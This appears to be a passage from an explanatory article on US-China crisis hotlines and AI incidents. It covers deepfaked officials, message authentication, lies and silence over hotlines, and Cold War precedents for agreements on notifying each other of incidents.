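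Fear of blame may delay messages as much as secrecy does. The two sides can agree that a notification is not an admission of legal responsibility and that neither will publish it without the other's consent. This would not stop leaks, but it would give officials less reason to hold messages for legal review. Triolo thinks the durability of the US-China channel will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

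### Forged messages and imitated voices

A hoax can cause a military alert even without AI. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister called President Asif Ali Zardari of Pakistan and threatened war. Pakistan reportedly put its air force on high alert for about a day. India said its minister had not made the call.

Software has since made this kind of imitation much easier. In 2024 US Senator Ben Cardin joined a live video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's former foreign minister, and became suspicious only when the questions became strange. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers. A familiar face or voice is now weak evidence of who is calling, and a displayed telephone number is not much better.

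Terminals can authenticate a message with a hash calculated from its text and a secret key, which officials exchange in person. If somebody changes "cancelled" to "continued", the hash will no longer match, and nobody without the key can calculate a new one. The number and time on each message let the receiving terminal reject a genuine notice that an enemy recorded in May and replayed in June.

Anyone who receives an urgent call outside the channel should end it and ask for confirmation through the authenticated line. If a video appears to show a president ordering an attack, the other government can also use the channel to ask whether it is genuine, and the two sides can agree on a standard form for that question too. A duty officer should still report a threatening call while checking it, since the call might be genuine and the adversary might have lost its secure equipment.

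Authentication shows that a message came from a terminal holding the right key, but a thief or a disloyal officer might have used that terminal, and even a legitimate sender might lie. Requiring a second person's approval at the sending end reduces the first risk and takes perhaps a minute.

### Lies, silence and playing for time

States have lied over the hotline. When Soviet forces entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter used it to protest to Leonid Brezhnev, who replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. Soviet troops had just killed the Afghan leader, and Carter said publicly that Brezhnev was not telling the truth. A state could similarly blame a deliberate act on an AI error, and outsiders would find that claim hard to disprove.

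A message can still be useful evidence if honest and dishonest states differ in how likely they are to send it. Suppose a commander thinks that a mistake and a deliberate attack are equally likely. A state that had made a mistake would send an explanation nine times in ten, while an attacker would send the same explanation three times in ten. Receiving it raises the chance of a mistake from 50 to 75 percent. If an attacker would also send it nine times in ten, the chance stays at 50 percent.

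Actions are usually stronger evidence than messages. If the aircraft turn back after 95 percent of mistakes but in only 5 percent of attacks, then seeing them turn back raises the chance of a mistake from 75 to about 98 percent. These figures are invented, and a careful attacker could send one aircraft home and another forward, but the example shows why a message should promise something the other side can observe.

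Stalling by the sender is most dangerous if the receiver stops preparing its defence while it waits for an explanation. The receiver can instead keep reversible precautions in place, continue checking its own sensors and give the sender a deadline. If the sender says that helicopters will be 20 nautical miles away by 14:35 and they are not, the receiver should give the explanation much less weight.

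Silence on a crisis channel is hard to interpret. A government may say nothing because it is hiding an attack, has not noticed its own error, or has officials still arguing over a draft. An agreement can require the recipient to send a short acknowledgement within, say, five minutes, confirming only that it received the message. If these acknowledgements normally arrive and one does not, staff learn that something has changed, though not necessarily what.

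### Agreements on AI incidents and other measures

Confidence-building measures, such as advance notices and rules for encounters, make a rival's behaviour easier to predict without limiting the weapons it may own. The closest precedent for reporting AI incidents is a US-Soviet agreement of September 1971, which required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation. It also covered unidentified objects detected by missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of nuclear war. Governments could write a similar duty for AI-related errors. The 1971 text is a useful model because it requires notification even when the cause of a dangerous event is still unknown.

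Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed another model in *AI and International Stability* (2021), an agreement on autonomous incidents based on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The naval agreement set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together, gave them signals to use and had the two navies review incidents every year. Horowitz and Scharre also discussed marking autonomous vehicles and keeping them out of certain areas. These ideas suit drones that can meet at sea, but they are much less useful for decision-support software, because nobody on a Chinese ship can see whether software helped choose it for boarding.

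Triolo thinks that before any notification system can work, each government would need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also expects the channel to need technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. A military version would need a similar reporting rule for units, because a foreign ministry cannot report an error that a commander has concealed.

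Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is a step toward that. The exchange might reduce accidents with commercial models, which armed forces also buy, but neither military is likely to show the other how it tests a targeting system. Notifying each other of movements and mistakes requires much less trust.

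Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that US-China relations may not allow much more than the September results. He said China thinks it can catch up with the United States in AI, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. The 1972 naval agreement gives some support to his case for dialogue, because the US and Soviet navies kept meeting through the tense early 1980s.

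Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. The governments could fill this gap without a new treaty. Duty officers from both countries could work through a fictional ship boarding, exchange messages about it and compare how each side had read them. They would quickly find out whether translation had changed "suspend" to "cancel", without having to reveal an AI model or an intelligence source.
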